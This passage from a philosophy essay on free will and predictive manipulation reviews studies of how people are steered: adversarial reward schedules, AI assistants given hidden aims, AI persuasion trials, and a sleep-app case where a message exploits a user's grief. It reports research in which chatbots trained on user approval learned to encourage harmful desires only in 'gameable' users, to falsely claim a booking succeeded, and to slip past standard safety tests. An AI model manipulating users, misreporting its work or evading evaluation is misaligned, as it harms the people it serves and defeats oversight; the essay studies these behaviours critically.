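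By that definition the donor gives freely, since he chooses and nobody coerces him. Rose and colleagues considered a similar objection to their work, that people who call Jill free may mean only that nobody coerced her. They answered it with the recreated universe, where participants estimated a probability and did not have to decide what "free" means. But someone may believe that human choices are never settled in advance and still use "free" to mean "not coerced". We can learn from the probabilities what people believe about decisions, but not whether they would stop calling choices free if they gave up that belief.

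### How far usage can settle the matter

Many participants who read about the tourist with the nut thought that the businessman exercised free will. This shows that the ordinary word "free" does not exclude every choice that someone else foresaw and arranged. Zimmerman claims that the word already excludes another's complete control. If he is right, almost nobody surveyed should call a controlled person free. But the tourist's control is incomplete because he gets only one act, and Zimmerman could say that his claim concerns a planner who could obtain any act.

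A defender of the operator argument could reply that ordinary usage is mistaken. Usage can survive a surprising discovery. Nahmias and Thompson point out that people who learn that solid objects are mostly empty space do not conclude that solidity is an illusion, but revise their idea of what makes things solid. People might do the same with free will if neuroscientists could predict their decisions. But a familiar way of thinking can also survive when it is wrong. Rose and colleagues cite experiments in which professional scientists, answering under time pressure, accepted statements such as that the sun gives out heat because warmth nurtures life, though astronomers would not change their theories because of those answers.

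So if 91% of students say that Jill is free, that is good evidence of what they mean by "free" but weaker evidence that she is free. Still, someone who rests premise 4 on common sense has to explain why most people do not apply it to a predicted vote, and apply it only weakly to the businessman who feared being scalded. Someone who rejects common sense needs another reason for the premise. If Rose and colleagues are right, compatibilists have a similar problem, because they could no longer claim that ordinary people had considered a settled future and judged it compatible with freedom.

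The samples also limit what we can conclude from the surveys about common sense. Rose and colleagues, Murray and Lombrozo, and Phillips and Shaw all recruited people in the United States through the same online service, and Nahmias and Thompson surveyed students at one American university. Most of the stories about influencers involve killing. Readers shocked by a murder may be less willing to excuse the murderer than to say that a skilful fundraiser was really behind a gift. Blame for a crime is also a different measure from credit for a good deed.

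Participants judged as observers whether Jill or the businessman could have chosen differently. Their answers depended partly on how hard they imagined it would be to refuse, and people may misjudge that. Researchers can check such guesses by asking observers to predict how many people will agree to a request, then making the request and counting how many do.

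## Experiments in foreseeing and steering individual choices

Researchers have to make a real request to find out how well observers judge whether a person could easily refuse. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Sommers and Bohns asked students in a psychology laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over. The experimenter, a fellow student in ordinary clothes, said only that they needed to take the phone outside for a moment to check for some things. Of 103 students, 100 agreed, 56 of them without hesitating. Another 100 students in the same laboratory only imagined the request. About 28% of these observers said they would hand over their phones, and 14% thought a reasonable person would.

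In a second experiment, 90% agreed to the same request, while only 12% of observers expected that they would. Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, asked to read people's web search histories, and 92% agreed, while 27% of observers said they would. The gap also appeared when they asked to search bags, and it persisted in a more representative sample in which observers could earn money for accurate predictions.

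These rates are close to the fundraiser's 99%, and rates for real police searches can be even higher. In six months of 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search, and all but three agreed. Sommers and Bohns offered online participants a dollar for guessing this rate almost exactly, and the average guess was about 65%.

Someone who predicted "yes" for every student in the first experiment would have been right 97% of the time without knowing anything about them. Knowing the students individually could have improved the predictions only by identifying the three who refused. People can predict about as accurately that a passer-by will tell them the time if asked politely, and nobody concludes that the passer-by has no free choice. So a high success rate doesn't show that an influencer understands a particular person, let alone controls that person.

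The operator argument also requires an approach that works where another would fail. The experimenters didn't tailor their wording to each student, and most students might have agreed to other wordings too. Earlier research by Bohns and others supports premise 3 better. It found that people were less likely to comply with requests made by flyer or email than with requests made face to face. An influencer who knew this could therefore choose to ask in person, and some people's answers would depend on that choice.

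### Whether such consent is voluntary

Sommers and Bohns think most of the students would have preferred to refuse but found it too hard. On a scale from 1 to 7, students who were asked to hand over their phones rated their freedom to refuse at 3.3 on average, while observers expected to feel freer (4.1). In the second experiment, 17 students who had handed over their phones thought a reasonable person would not have done so.

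Telling people that they could refuse did not significantly reduce agreement. In the second experiment, Sommers and Bohns told half the students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their payment. Most of these students believed it, but 83% still agreed, compared with 90% of the others. With only about 50 students in each group, the results are compatible with the warning having no effect and with it reducing agreement by 20 percentage points. Sommers and Bohns conclude that the pressure is social, because a warning does not make it less awkward to turn down someone who is standing there waiting.

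They also consider whether some students agreed without thinking. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier as readily when he said he had to make copies as when he said he was in a rush. A student who gives up a phone without thinking is a little like the gaoler who obeys a whistle. But 28 students asked a question first, mostly to clarify the instructions, and embarrassment would explain the high rate of agreement equally well.

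American police can search someone without a warrant or grounds for suspicion if the person voluntarily consents. Judges have disagreed about what near-universal consent shows. In *Ohio v. Robinette* (1996), a lawyer told the Supreme Court that one officer had carried out 786 such searches in a year without a refusal. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that "the fact that it's effective doesn't show that it's unlawful". Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought that so many drivers would act against their own interests only if they believed the law required them to agree. In 2002 New Jersey's highest court considered figures showing that 95% of drivers consented even though police had to tell them they could refuse. It barred officers from asking for consent at ordinary traffic stops unless they had reasonable grounds for suspicion.

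Stevens inferred from how often the drivers agreed to something they had good reason to refuse that they were probably mistaken or under pressure. He did not argue that the officer's ability to predict their agreement made them unfree. By Stevens's reasoning, a donor's 99% likelihood of giving is suspicious if he dislikes giving, but not if he cares about the charity.

The students' consent seems less free than the gift of a donor who cares about the charity, but it is not clear that they were unable to refuse. In the second experiment, 14 of 105 refused. Nobody tested whether the others would have asked for their phones back if they had, say, seen the experimenter reading their messages. Such a test would have shown whether they could respond to a strong reason or were more like Luke the agoraphobic. Sommers and Bohns acknowledge that they can't say what rating on their scale would make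 consent legally involuntary.

### Training a program to steer people

Other researchers have built programs that choose their approach to each person as they learn more about them. In an early example, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, worked in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network on the choices of people who had done a simple task under ordinary conditions. After each turn the network updated its summary of the person's choices and rewards so far, and from this it predicted the next choice.
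2. They trained a second program, the adversary, to get the network to choose what the researchers wanted. The adversary learned by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of practice steps, which would have taken far too long with people.
3. They used the adversary on new people. In two of their three tasks, the network followed each person's choices, and the adversary used its summary to decide what to do next.

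The network gave the adversary conditional forecasts of how someone with a given history would respond to each move. One task tested whether those forecasts held for real people. On each of 100 turns, a person chose between two squares on a screen and saw whether the choice had earned a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. On average, 157 people still chose the researchers' preselected square on 70% of turns, compared with 50% if they had chosen both squares equally often.

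The adversary steered people toward the target square mainly by placing the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose it. It rewarded the target square early on, then less often once the person had settled on it. If the person strayed, it briefly rewarded the target square more often.

The adversary worked less well on people than on the network trained on human data, which chose the target square 76% of the time. In simulations, the method also depended on having the right model of the chooser. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary on a standard learning algorithm instead of human data, it got the same network to choose the target square only 58% of the time.

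In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols and received no information about the individual. People made 11.7 mistakes in 350 turns, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Dezfouli and colleagues call this an achievement in such a simple task, but the mistakes were slips, and it is doubtful that a slip is a choice.

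The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of it. The researchers tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which chose how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible made generous repayments early on, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a program that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to equalize the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap.

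The two-square task is the closest of these to the fundraiser's case. Each reward was real, and it made sense for people to prefer the square that had paid them more often. But the adversary controlled which rewards they found, much as the fundraiser decides whether the donor reads about last year's results or this year's deficit. People also had little reason to be careful, since each reward was worth one cent.

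### A competition in steering

The two-square task came from a competition announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). Contestants designed reward schedules to steer people as far as possible towards one of two options, but had to assign 25 rewards to each. Some relied on psychological rules of thumb, such as the power of first impressions. Others searched for the best schedule using a mathematical model of how people choose, which the organisers called choice engineering. Dan and Loewenstein calculated that there were about 6 × 10^46 possible schedules, even excluding those that adapted to the person's choices. In their simulations, an engineered schedule produced a 64% preference for the target option.

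*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reported that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to AlphaGalileo's *Beyond intuition*, the best schedule used a model that Plonsky had designed with Ido Erev. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, each of whom faced only one entry. An entrant's own account, *Behind RaCaS*, ranks a different algorithm first, with an average preference of 69.8%. The two accounts may refer to different tracks, because one track used schedules fixed in advance and the other let schedules adapt to each person.

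The entrants who designed RaCaS had noticed that people testing their earlier schedules often said they had worked out the logic. So they gave the favoured option a regular pattern of rewards, which became less predictable for a while if the person chose the other option. If they are right about why this worked, people stayed with an option partly because they felt they understood it. A person's feeling of being in control may therefore be poor evidence that nobody is steering them.

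A preference of about 70% is far from near certainty. The imagined influencer, with ten messages and perfect foresight, succeeded 97% of the time. These contestants had vastly more schedules to choose from but were much less successful, partly because the rules required them to reward both options equally. They also had imperfect models of the people they were steering, and no number of schedules could make up for that.

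The averages conceal large differences between people. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) fitted very small neural networks to people's choices in the two-square task and the symbol task, then examined where each person's preferences would settle if the same kind of result kept recurring. In the two-square task, they found that an adversary could reverse the preference people settled on after going unrewarded. A person's settling point before the adversary acted was correlated with how far the adversary moved them (r = −0.60), and 36% of people resisted the adversary.

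George and colleagues therefore say that individuals' susceptibility can be predicted before any manipulation begins. But a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about a third of the variation between people, so someone who used the predictions to pick easy targets would often be wrong. George and colleagues propose using the same measurements to protect users, by checking their records for preferences that drift further than they naturally would. This check could show that a reward schedule had changed someone's habits, but not whether the person would object to the change.

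### Assistants with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people imaginary decisions about spending money or handling emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant and rated them again. One group had a neutral assistant that aimed to help them. Another group's assistant had a hidden instruction to steer them towards a harmful option, and a third group's had the same instruction plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

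In the financial decisions, people moved towards a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant. For the neutral assistant, the abstract gives 36% but the results section gives 28%. In the emotional decisions, the rates were about 42% for the manipulative assistants and 13% for the neutral one. The tactics made little difference to these rates, so a hidden aim seems to have been enough to shift people's choices. Most people who had talked to a manipulative assistant still described it as helpful.

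The assistants changed the outcome in roughly three cases in ten, without detailed knowledge of the person. The decisions were imaginary, however, and people might have checked an assistant's advice more carefully if they had been spending their own money. Trials of personalised AI persuasion test whether detailed knowledge of the person increases the effect.

These results do not support premise 4, because the assistants hid their aims, diverted attention from better options and sometimes invented facts. Someone who chooses a product because of an invented fact is mistaken about what he is buying, and courts treat such mistakes as a reason to doubt consent. The fundraiser's letter is truthful and does not depend on any such mistake.

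### Telling people that an AI has already predicted them

In all these experiments, the influencer used forecasts or tactics that the target knew little about. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) instead told people that an AI had predicted what they would do, although it had made no real prediction.

They based their experiments on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A participant can take Box B alone or take both Box A and Box B. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The researchers tell her that the prediction has already settled what is in Box B and that nothing she does now can change it. Her possible winnings are:

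| Her choice | AI predicted Box B only | AI predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Box B only | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

She gets a dollar more by taking both boxes, whatever the AI predicted. Yet if the AI is usually right, people who take only Box B will usually get $3, and people who take both will usually get $1. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. Some say she should consider only what her choice can cause, which favours taking both boxes. Others say she should also treat her choice as evidence about what the AI predicted, which can favour taking only Box B.

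Naito and Shirado ran four studies with 1,305 people. In the first, 41 of 100 people gave up a guaranteed dollar and took only Box B when an AI had supposedly made the prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had decided what was in the box. In the second study, with 601 participants, the figures were 45% and 15%. Chatting with an AI about their decision-making beforehand made little difference, with 42% of those participants taking only Box B. Across both studies combined, the AI label multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

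In the third study, 303 people considered more realistic situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer someone a job, based on a prediction of whether he will accept interviews elsewhere. He must now decide whether to accept another interview. Across three such situations, people gave up the extra opportunity in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one and 36.6% when human experts had, so the effect is not limited to AI.

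In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds of the box task and learned the result after each. For half of them the AI always predicted both boxes, and the share taking only Box B gradually fell, to 31% in the last round. Naito and Shirado compare this with the 15% who took only Box B with a random generator in the second study, and conclude that the effect survived repeated failures. But in the first study 26% did so with the random wheel, so the gap may be smaller than it appears. The AI's average accuracy rose from 51% to 59% over the five rounds because people changed their behaviour to match its predictions, which stayed the same throughout.

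Naito and Shirado suggest that people who took only Box B had begun to treat their choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. Believing in the prediction seems to narrow the outcomes these people consider, from the four in the table to the two in which the AI is right. Their written explanations often mentioned the prediction, which fits this account, but the researchers did not directly measure which outcomes people had in mind.

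People's estimates of the AI's accuracy also weaken the explanation. If the AI is right with probability *q* whichever option a person chooses, taking Box B alone is worth 3*q* dollars on average, and taking both is worth *q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 3*q*. Box B alone is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. In the second study, people thought on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, and those who took one box and those who took both gave similar estimates. At 62%, Box B alone is worth $1.86 and both boxes $2.14, so even someone who treats her choice as evidence of what the AI predicted should take both. Naito and Shirado recognise that belief in the AI's accuracy can't explain the behaviour alone, and add that people may differ in how strongly they tend to act as they expect to. Some participants may also have doubted that the contents of Box B were already settled.

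The study suggests that an influencer may not need a forecast, because pretending to have one can change what people do. If someone claims to know what her target will do and then gets the result she wants, this does not show that premise 1 is true of her.

The participants were free to take the extra dollar. But those who left it because they trusted the AI's prediction were acting on a false belief, since the AI had predicted nothing. If the researchers had told them this beforehand, they would have lost that reason to leave the dollar. They resemble a donor who gives because of a false promise to match his gift. Participants' beliefs about free will had no detectable relationship with their choices.

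### Predicting a group and predicting a person

A model can correctly predict that 60% of people will choose one of two options, but without information that distinguishes one person from another, its best guess about each individual will be wrong 40% of the time. Many reports of how well models predict human behaviour concern groups. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019), for example, describes a contest in which entrants had to predict the average rate at which people would choose an option in each of 60 problems, so they could win without being able to predict what any particular person would do.

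Centaur, a newer language model trained on data from many psychology experiments, can predict a person's choices one at a time from their record so far. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a further test, in which the model had to make a whole series of choices itself. One of two options paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and halfway through they swapped. Centaur's choices did not match those of people, and in some runs it wavered between the options as though choosing at random instead of following the rewards. To predict how a person would respond over time to approaches that nobody has tried on him yet, an influencer needs a model that can pass this kind of test.

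Researchers also build "digital twins", usually language models that are given a person's answers to interviews or surveys and then answer new questions as that person would. A twin's accuracy means little without a comparison. In the phone experiment, a twin that was right about 97% of the students would have done no better than always guessing "yes". Accuracy also has an upper limit, because people do not always give the same answer twice. If someone repeats his answers only 80% of the time, a twin that exactly copies his first answers will match 80% of his second ones.

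Predicting someone's opinions from his earlier opinions is also a plain forecast, whereas the operator argument requires the twin to know that he would agree to one approach and refuse another. Nobody can check this directly for a single occasion, because the influencer can use only one approach first. In the second box study, 45% of people took only Box B with the AI label and 15% did without it, so the label changed the choices of at least 30 people in 100, but nobody can tell from the results which people they were.

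Researchers could still test a twin's conditional forecasts by using it to identify people who would hand over their phones if asked in person but refuse if asked by email, then randomly choosing which of them to ask each way. If the forecasts were almost always right, almost everyone asked in person would agree and almost everyone emailed would refuse, so the agreement rates would differ by nearly 100 percentage points. In the experiments with AI assistants and boxes, the difference between approaches was about 30 points, but those researchers had not tried to pick out the people whom the approach would sway.

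## AI systems that model their users

Most people in those experiments dealt with the influencer only once. Someone who talks to an AI assistant every day may tell it about her health, her debts and her marriage, and the company that runs it can keep what she says. The company might then make better conditional forecasts about her than the fundraiser makes about the donor. But it could know many facts about her without knowing how she would respond to one approach rather than another.

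### Where the forecasts could come from

Many assistants store summaries of past conversations. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot of this kind at Google DeepMind, in conversations about relationships on five consecutive days. Each night they summarized what a person had said so far, and they gave the chatbot the summary the next day. For another group, they gave the chatbot a description based on a long questionnaire, with scores turned into phrases such as "likes mental challenges".

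Saved memories like these mostly support plain forecasts. If a user has mentioned that her sister will marry in June, an advertiser can guess that she will buy a present. The memories support conditional forecasts only if they also record what she did after each kind of request, for example, that she ignored two warnings about money but acted on a third that mentioned her children.

A chatbot can also infer things that a user has never stated. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes how people reacted to seeing a chatbot's internal estimates of their demographic characteristics. One participant said, "I never thought that the chatbot would have a model of you." Five found it uncomfortable, though another preferred seeing and adjusting the estimates to having them stay hidden. Someone trying to influence a user could combine an inferred age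 or income with records of how similar people responded to each appeal, and so forecast how people like the user would respond if shown each one.

Simulating a person is the most direct way to forecast how she would respond to different messages. A company can instruct a language model to answer as a particular customer would, test twenty messages on it and send her the one that worked best. This is a commercial use of a digital twin, and the forecasts are only as accurate as the twin.

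Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built something close to the influencer with ten messages. They trained a program on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, a chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies, depending on the study, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This moved people's opinions a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale with freely available models, and an average of 0.6 points with the developers' own advanced models.

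The imagined influencer gained far more from choosing among her messages, but her forecasts were perfect and the target's responses to the messages were independent of one another. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the advanced models gained less because their drafts were more alike. If a listener distrusts the government, twenty similar arguments for a government policy are likely to fail together.

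### What personal data adds to persuasion

An AI system may persuade someone because of what it has learned about her, or because it argues well with everybody. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary the personal data and keep everything else the same.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an early trial in which 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponents, their odds of moving towards its position were 81.7% higher than those of people who debated a human. If 30% of people had moved after debating a human, for example, about 44% would have moved after debating GPT-4 with this information. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. These results suggest that personal data helped, but both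 comparisons are with human debaters, so neither directly measures how much the data improved GPT-4's own performance.

Later results were mixed. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which a model received up to ten demographic and political facts about each reader. Its messages changed readers' opinions, but giving it more facts did not make them more persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong type of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so an influencer with an inaccurate user model may do worse than one with none.

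The 2025 trials that tested the reply-choosing program also provide the largest test of personal data, with 76,977 people in the UK and 707 political issues. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods:

1. They gave the chatbot the person's starting opinion and her written explanation of it.
2. They trained models on conversations labelled with the opinions, explanations and nine further facts, such as age and party.
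3. They gave the reply-choosing program the same information.

A typical persuasive conversation moved opinions 9.4 points. Using personal data added an average of 0.43 points, less than a twentieth of that, and no method of using it added more than one point in any study. Telling the chatbot to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to persuade.

These trials used limited data compared with a year of private conversations, so richer user models might add more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, makes the related point that because personal data gives a persuader more options, the useful question is which way of using the data works best, and by how much. That is fair, but extra options help a persuader only if she can tell which is better, and the 0.43 points suggest that current systems often can't.

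*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose issues they expected to argue well and were paid for time to prepare. They moved opinions 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

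The researchers attribute this advantage to the amount of information the AI systems gave, not to knowledge of the listener. The systems averaged 294 words a reply and about 37 checkable claims a conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters. By then, the researchers had also coached the debaters on the AI system that beat them. So the largest known advantage over expert persuaders comes from giving every listener more reasons, or apparent reasons, than a person could type, not from anything like the fundraiser's records.

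The same team then asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers, from a firm that had once collected for the charity, raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, they detected neither effect. The effect on opinions in the earlier studies had also shrunk after five to ten months, from 12.9 points to 1.9.

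Opinions may be a poor guide to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI system increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The small effect of personal data on opinions therefore doesn't show that its effect on actions is equally small. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so the conversation seems to have prompted them to act on an existing motive more than it gave them a new one.

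Akbulut and colleagues followed 992 people over five days of conversations with a chatbot. Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions, and at first they were less willing to follow its advice. The memory group was less willing even on the first day, when the chatbot had nothing yet to remember. Its instructions to personalise replies were already in place, and these may have put people off. Over the week, the number of personal details people mentioned rose faster with the chatbot that had a memory. If that result holds up, people may disclose more to a system because it models them, which gives it more information to add to the model.

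One small study suggests that private signals could help a persuader more. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Before they knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it received the measurements. But only this version was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and it also asked fewer questions, so its change in manner might explain the result even if the measurements themselves didn't help.

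### The distance from 99%

None of these systems approaches the success rate of the fundraiser's better letter. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports one of the larger effects on a real choice. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a large catalogue, in which they had randomly designated one book in five as "sponsored". When an AI assistant only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of readers chose one. When it also had instructions to persuade, 61.2% did.

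At least 34 readers in 100 therefore chose a sponsored book because of the persuasion. This strongly supports the third premise of the operator argument, that the target's choice depends on the influencer's. But the first premise is not true of the company running such an assistant, because nearly four readers in ten still chose another book and nobody knew beforehand which readers would. The researchers did not choose the sponsored books to suit each reader, so an advertiser who did might do better.

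The steering did not require predicting how each person would respond to a given influence. An influencer can change a third of people's choices with a method that works fairly well on average, much as the experimenters got nearly every student's phone without knowing the students. Good forecasts for each person would give the influencer more power, but the trials so far give little reason to think that anyone has them.

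### Learning which users are easy

A company can end up with a system that acts on each user's weaknesses without ever asking for a forecast of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when developers train a chatbot to win its users' approval, such as a thumbs-up. Another language model simulated the users, including which replies they would approve of.

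In one setting, users described a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful desire, and gave them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent. The others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful desires and give the rest appropriate advice. Before the experiment, the chatbot had been through safety training and rarely behaved badly. The researchers got similar results with other models.

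Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training had little effect on the chatbot's behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings but backfired in one, where the chatbot could not complete a booking. Without the filter, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, but with the filter it learned to talk the user out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the harmful behaviour because the chatbot behaved normally with nearly all users.

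Williams and colleagues tested no real users, so their work does not show how much power such a chatbot would have over people. It does show that training can produce a conditional forecast that nobody has written down. The trained chatbot responds to cues in the conversation as if it had a table of what each sort of user will reward. This can happen even if the developer wanted only satisfied customers and no employee picked out anyone as an easy target.

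The case also shows that the chatbot's behaviour is wrong for a reason other than the user's predictability. In the simulation, a user who rewards sound advice is about as predictable as one who rewards encouragement to take drugs, and the chatbot adapts to both. Only the second has grounds for complaint, because the chatbot encourages a weakness that harms her.

### What each view implies

If predictable choices can be free, an AI system does not turn its user into a tool merely by modeling her in detail. We still have to ask whether the system told her the truth, whether she weighed what it said, and whether it influenced her through a weakness such as a craving.

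Listeners in the persuasion trials received arguments and had time to answer them, so their judgement was at least engaged. But in the most persuasive versions in the 2025 trials, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no connection between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether listeners thought the persuader had lied. Someone who changes her vote because of an invented statistic is mistaken about her reasons, like the donor who believes in a matching gift that does not exist. She would be just as mistaken if nobody had predicted her response.

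The book trial is a harder case for this view. The assistants rarely invented facts, but they described sponsored books at length and enthusiastically, while adding warnings about the others or dismissing them in a flat sentence. The warnings and flat descriptions were more strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book than any form of praise, though the researchers didn't vary these tactics separately. A reader could weigh everything she read and still be choosing from descriptions written to favor the sponsored books. The fundraiser's silence about this year's deficit raises the same difficulty.

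If Zimmerman is right, nobody under another's complete control is free. A company whose system searches for a message that will make a user buy, and always finds one, could then not defend itself by saying that she chose freely, even if the message was true and the purchase was good for her. An assistant that found a sure way to persuade a diabetic to take his insulin would also leave him unfree.

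No present company has such control, so the view hardly applies to existing products unless control takes away freedom by degrees. Someone might hold that a reader steered with 61% success has lost some freedom and one steered with 99% success has lost more. Zimmerman's stories do not establish this, because they concern a planner who can get a person to do anything. Anyone who holds this view would also have to account for the honest man, whose wife could get him to return a wallet every time just by reminding him whose it was.

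Like the fundraiser who adapts, an assistant that reads the user's last message before choosing its reply can answer an objection, or drop an argument that fails and start another. In the 2025 trials, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. By the sourcehood test, a company with such an assistant is a stronger source of the user's choice than a company that sends everyone the same letter, even if neither can predict her well.

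The two views differ more about the user's responsibility than about the company's. If she is free, she shares responsibility for what she did, but this does not excuse the company, just as a gaoler's free decision to take a bribe does not excuse the prisoner who offered it. Suppose an assistant persuades her to invest her brother's savings and she loses them. On the first view, he can blame her. On the second, if the control was complete, his complaint is against the company. The views also disagree about an appeal that is true, relevant and certain to succeed.

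### One conversation under three rules

Suppose Nadia has used a sleep-coaching app for a free month. She has told its assistant that her father died in the spring and that the nights are the worst part. She has also asked it to help her stop looking at her phone in bed. The company wants to sell her a yearly plan for £90, which is cheaper than paying £12 a month only if she stays for at least eight months.

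The company tests three messages on a simulation of Nadia. A standard notice lists both plans. A progress message lists both after truthfully telling her that she has slept 35 minutes longer a night since she joined. A third message arrives at one in the morning, mentions only the yearly plan and says that her father would not want her to face these nights alone. The example assumes that the forecasts are accurate, to give the operator argument its best case. The last column gives the forecast if she also learns why the company picked the message and what the others contained.

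| Appeal | Chance that she buys the yearly plan | Chance after full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Standard notice | 40% | 40% |
| Progress message | 70% | 65% |
| Message about her father | 95% | 50% |

The company sends her the third message, and she buys. In at least 55 of every 100 cases like this one, she would buy after this message but not after the standard notice.

A rule against forecasting whether a user will comply would stop the company from running the simulation, but the company could still notice that sales rose after the message about a dead parent and send it to every bereaved customer. The rule would also interfere with the help Nadia asked for. The assistant has learned that she ignores a reminder at eleven but puts the phone away if one comes at a quarter past ten, which is a forecast of compliance. The rule would be hard to enforce against a system like the one Williams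 and colleagues trained, because its forecasts are part of how it replies and there is no separate component to remove.

A better-targeted rule would allow forecasts for helping the user but not for selecting appeals to her. The assistant could time its reminders, but the company could not use the simulation to choose a sales message. This would prohibit what the second premise of the operator argument describes, an influencer picking an approach because it will work. But help and appeals overlap. If Nadia's sleep gets worse and she should see a doctor, which she has always avoided, finding the words that will persuade her to go both helps her and selects an appeal. The rule works better if "helping" means serving aims she has set herself, and she did ask for help with her sleep. Even so, it would forbid the company to choose the progress message for her, though the message is true, bears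 on whether the plan is worth buying and shows her both prices. Someone who thinks predictable choices can be free will find that too strict. The rule would also let the company send the message about her father to everyone without a forecast.

The third possible rule applies the disclosure test by requiring that an appeal still work after the company discloses how and why it chose that appeal. Disclosure lowers the chance of a purchase by only five points for the progress message, but by 45 for the message about Nadia's father. At least 45 times in 100, then, she would buy after the message about her father only because she did not know what the company was doing. Yet she would still buy half the time after disclosure, which is more often than after the standard notice. The rule must therefore depend on how many of the people who agreed would have refused if they had known, and not only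 on whether the appeal still beats the alternative.

No company could check this for Nadia alone, because she can't both know its method and not know it. But it could disclose the method to a random half of its customers and compare the two halves. Salvi and colleagues did something similar in the book trial. They warned one group that the assistant would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% still chose one, which was not a statistically significant drop from 61.2%. On a lenient reading of the rule, the assistant passes. But the label did not disclose that the assistant was still belittling the other books.

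Fuller disclosure also had little effect. After their choice, readers could keep the book or take a dollar instead. When the researchers then told them about the promotion and let them choose again, the proportion keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, from roughly a third. Most who had kept it still did. They may have liked the book, or they may have lost interest in the alternatives after reading dull descriptions and not wanted to restart the search for one choice. An appeal can keep its effect after disclosure because it was a good one or because its effects are hard to undo.

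An appeal could also fail the disclosure rule for the wrong reason, as when someone refuses only because she resents being predicted. In the headset study, the chatbot's advantage fell from 1.42 points to 0.33 after people learned about the sensing. This is limited evidence for the rule because the disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity may explain part of the fall.

A rule against exploiting grief would stop the message about Nadia's father whether the company found it by simulation, by looking at sales figures or by guesswork. It would not affect the reminders, the doctor or the progress message. The rule's drawback is that somebody has to decide which feelings count as weaknesses, since a charity for bereaved families has a good reason to mention grief.

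### Published rules on manipulation

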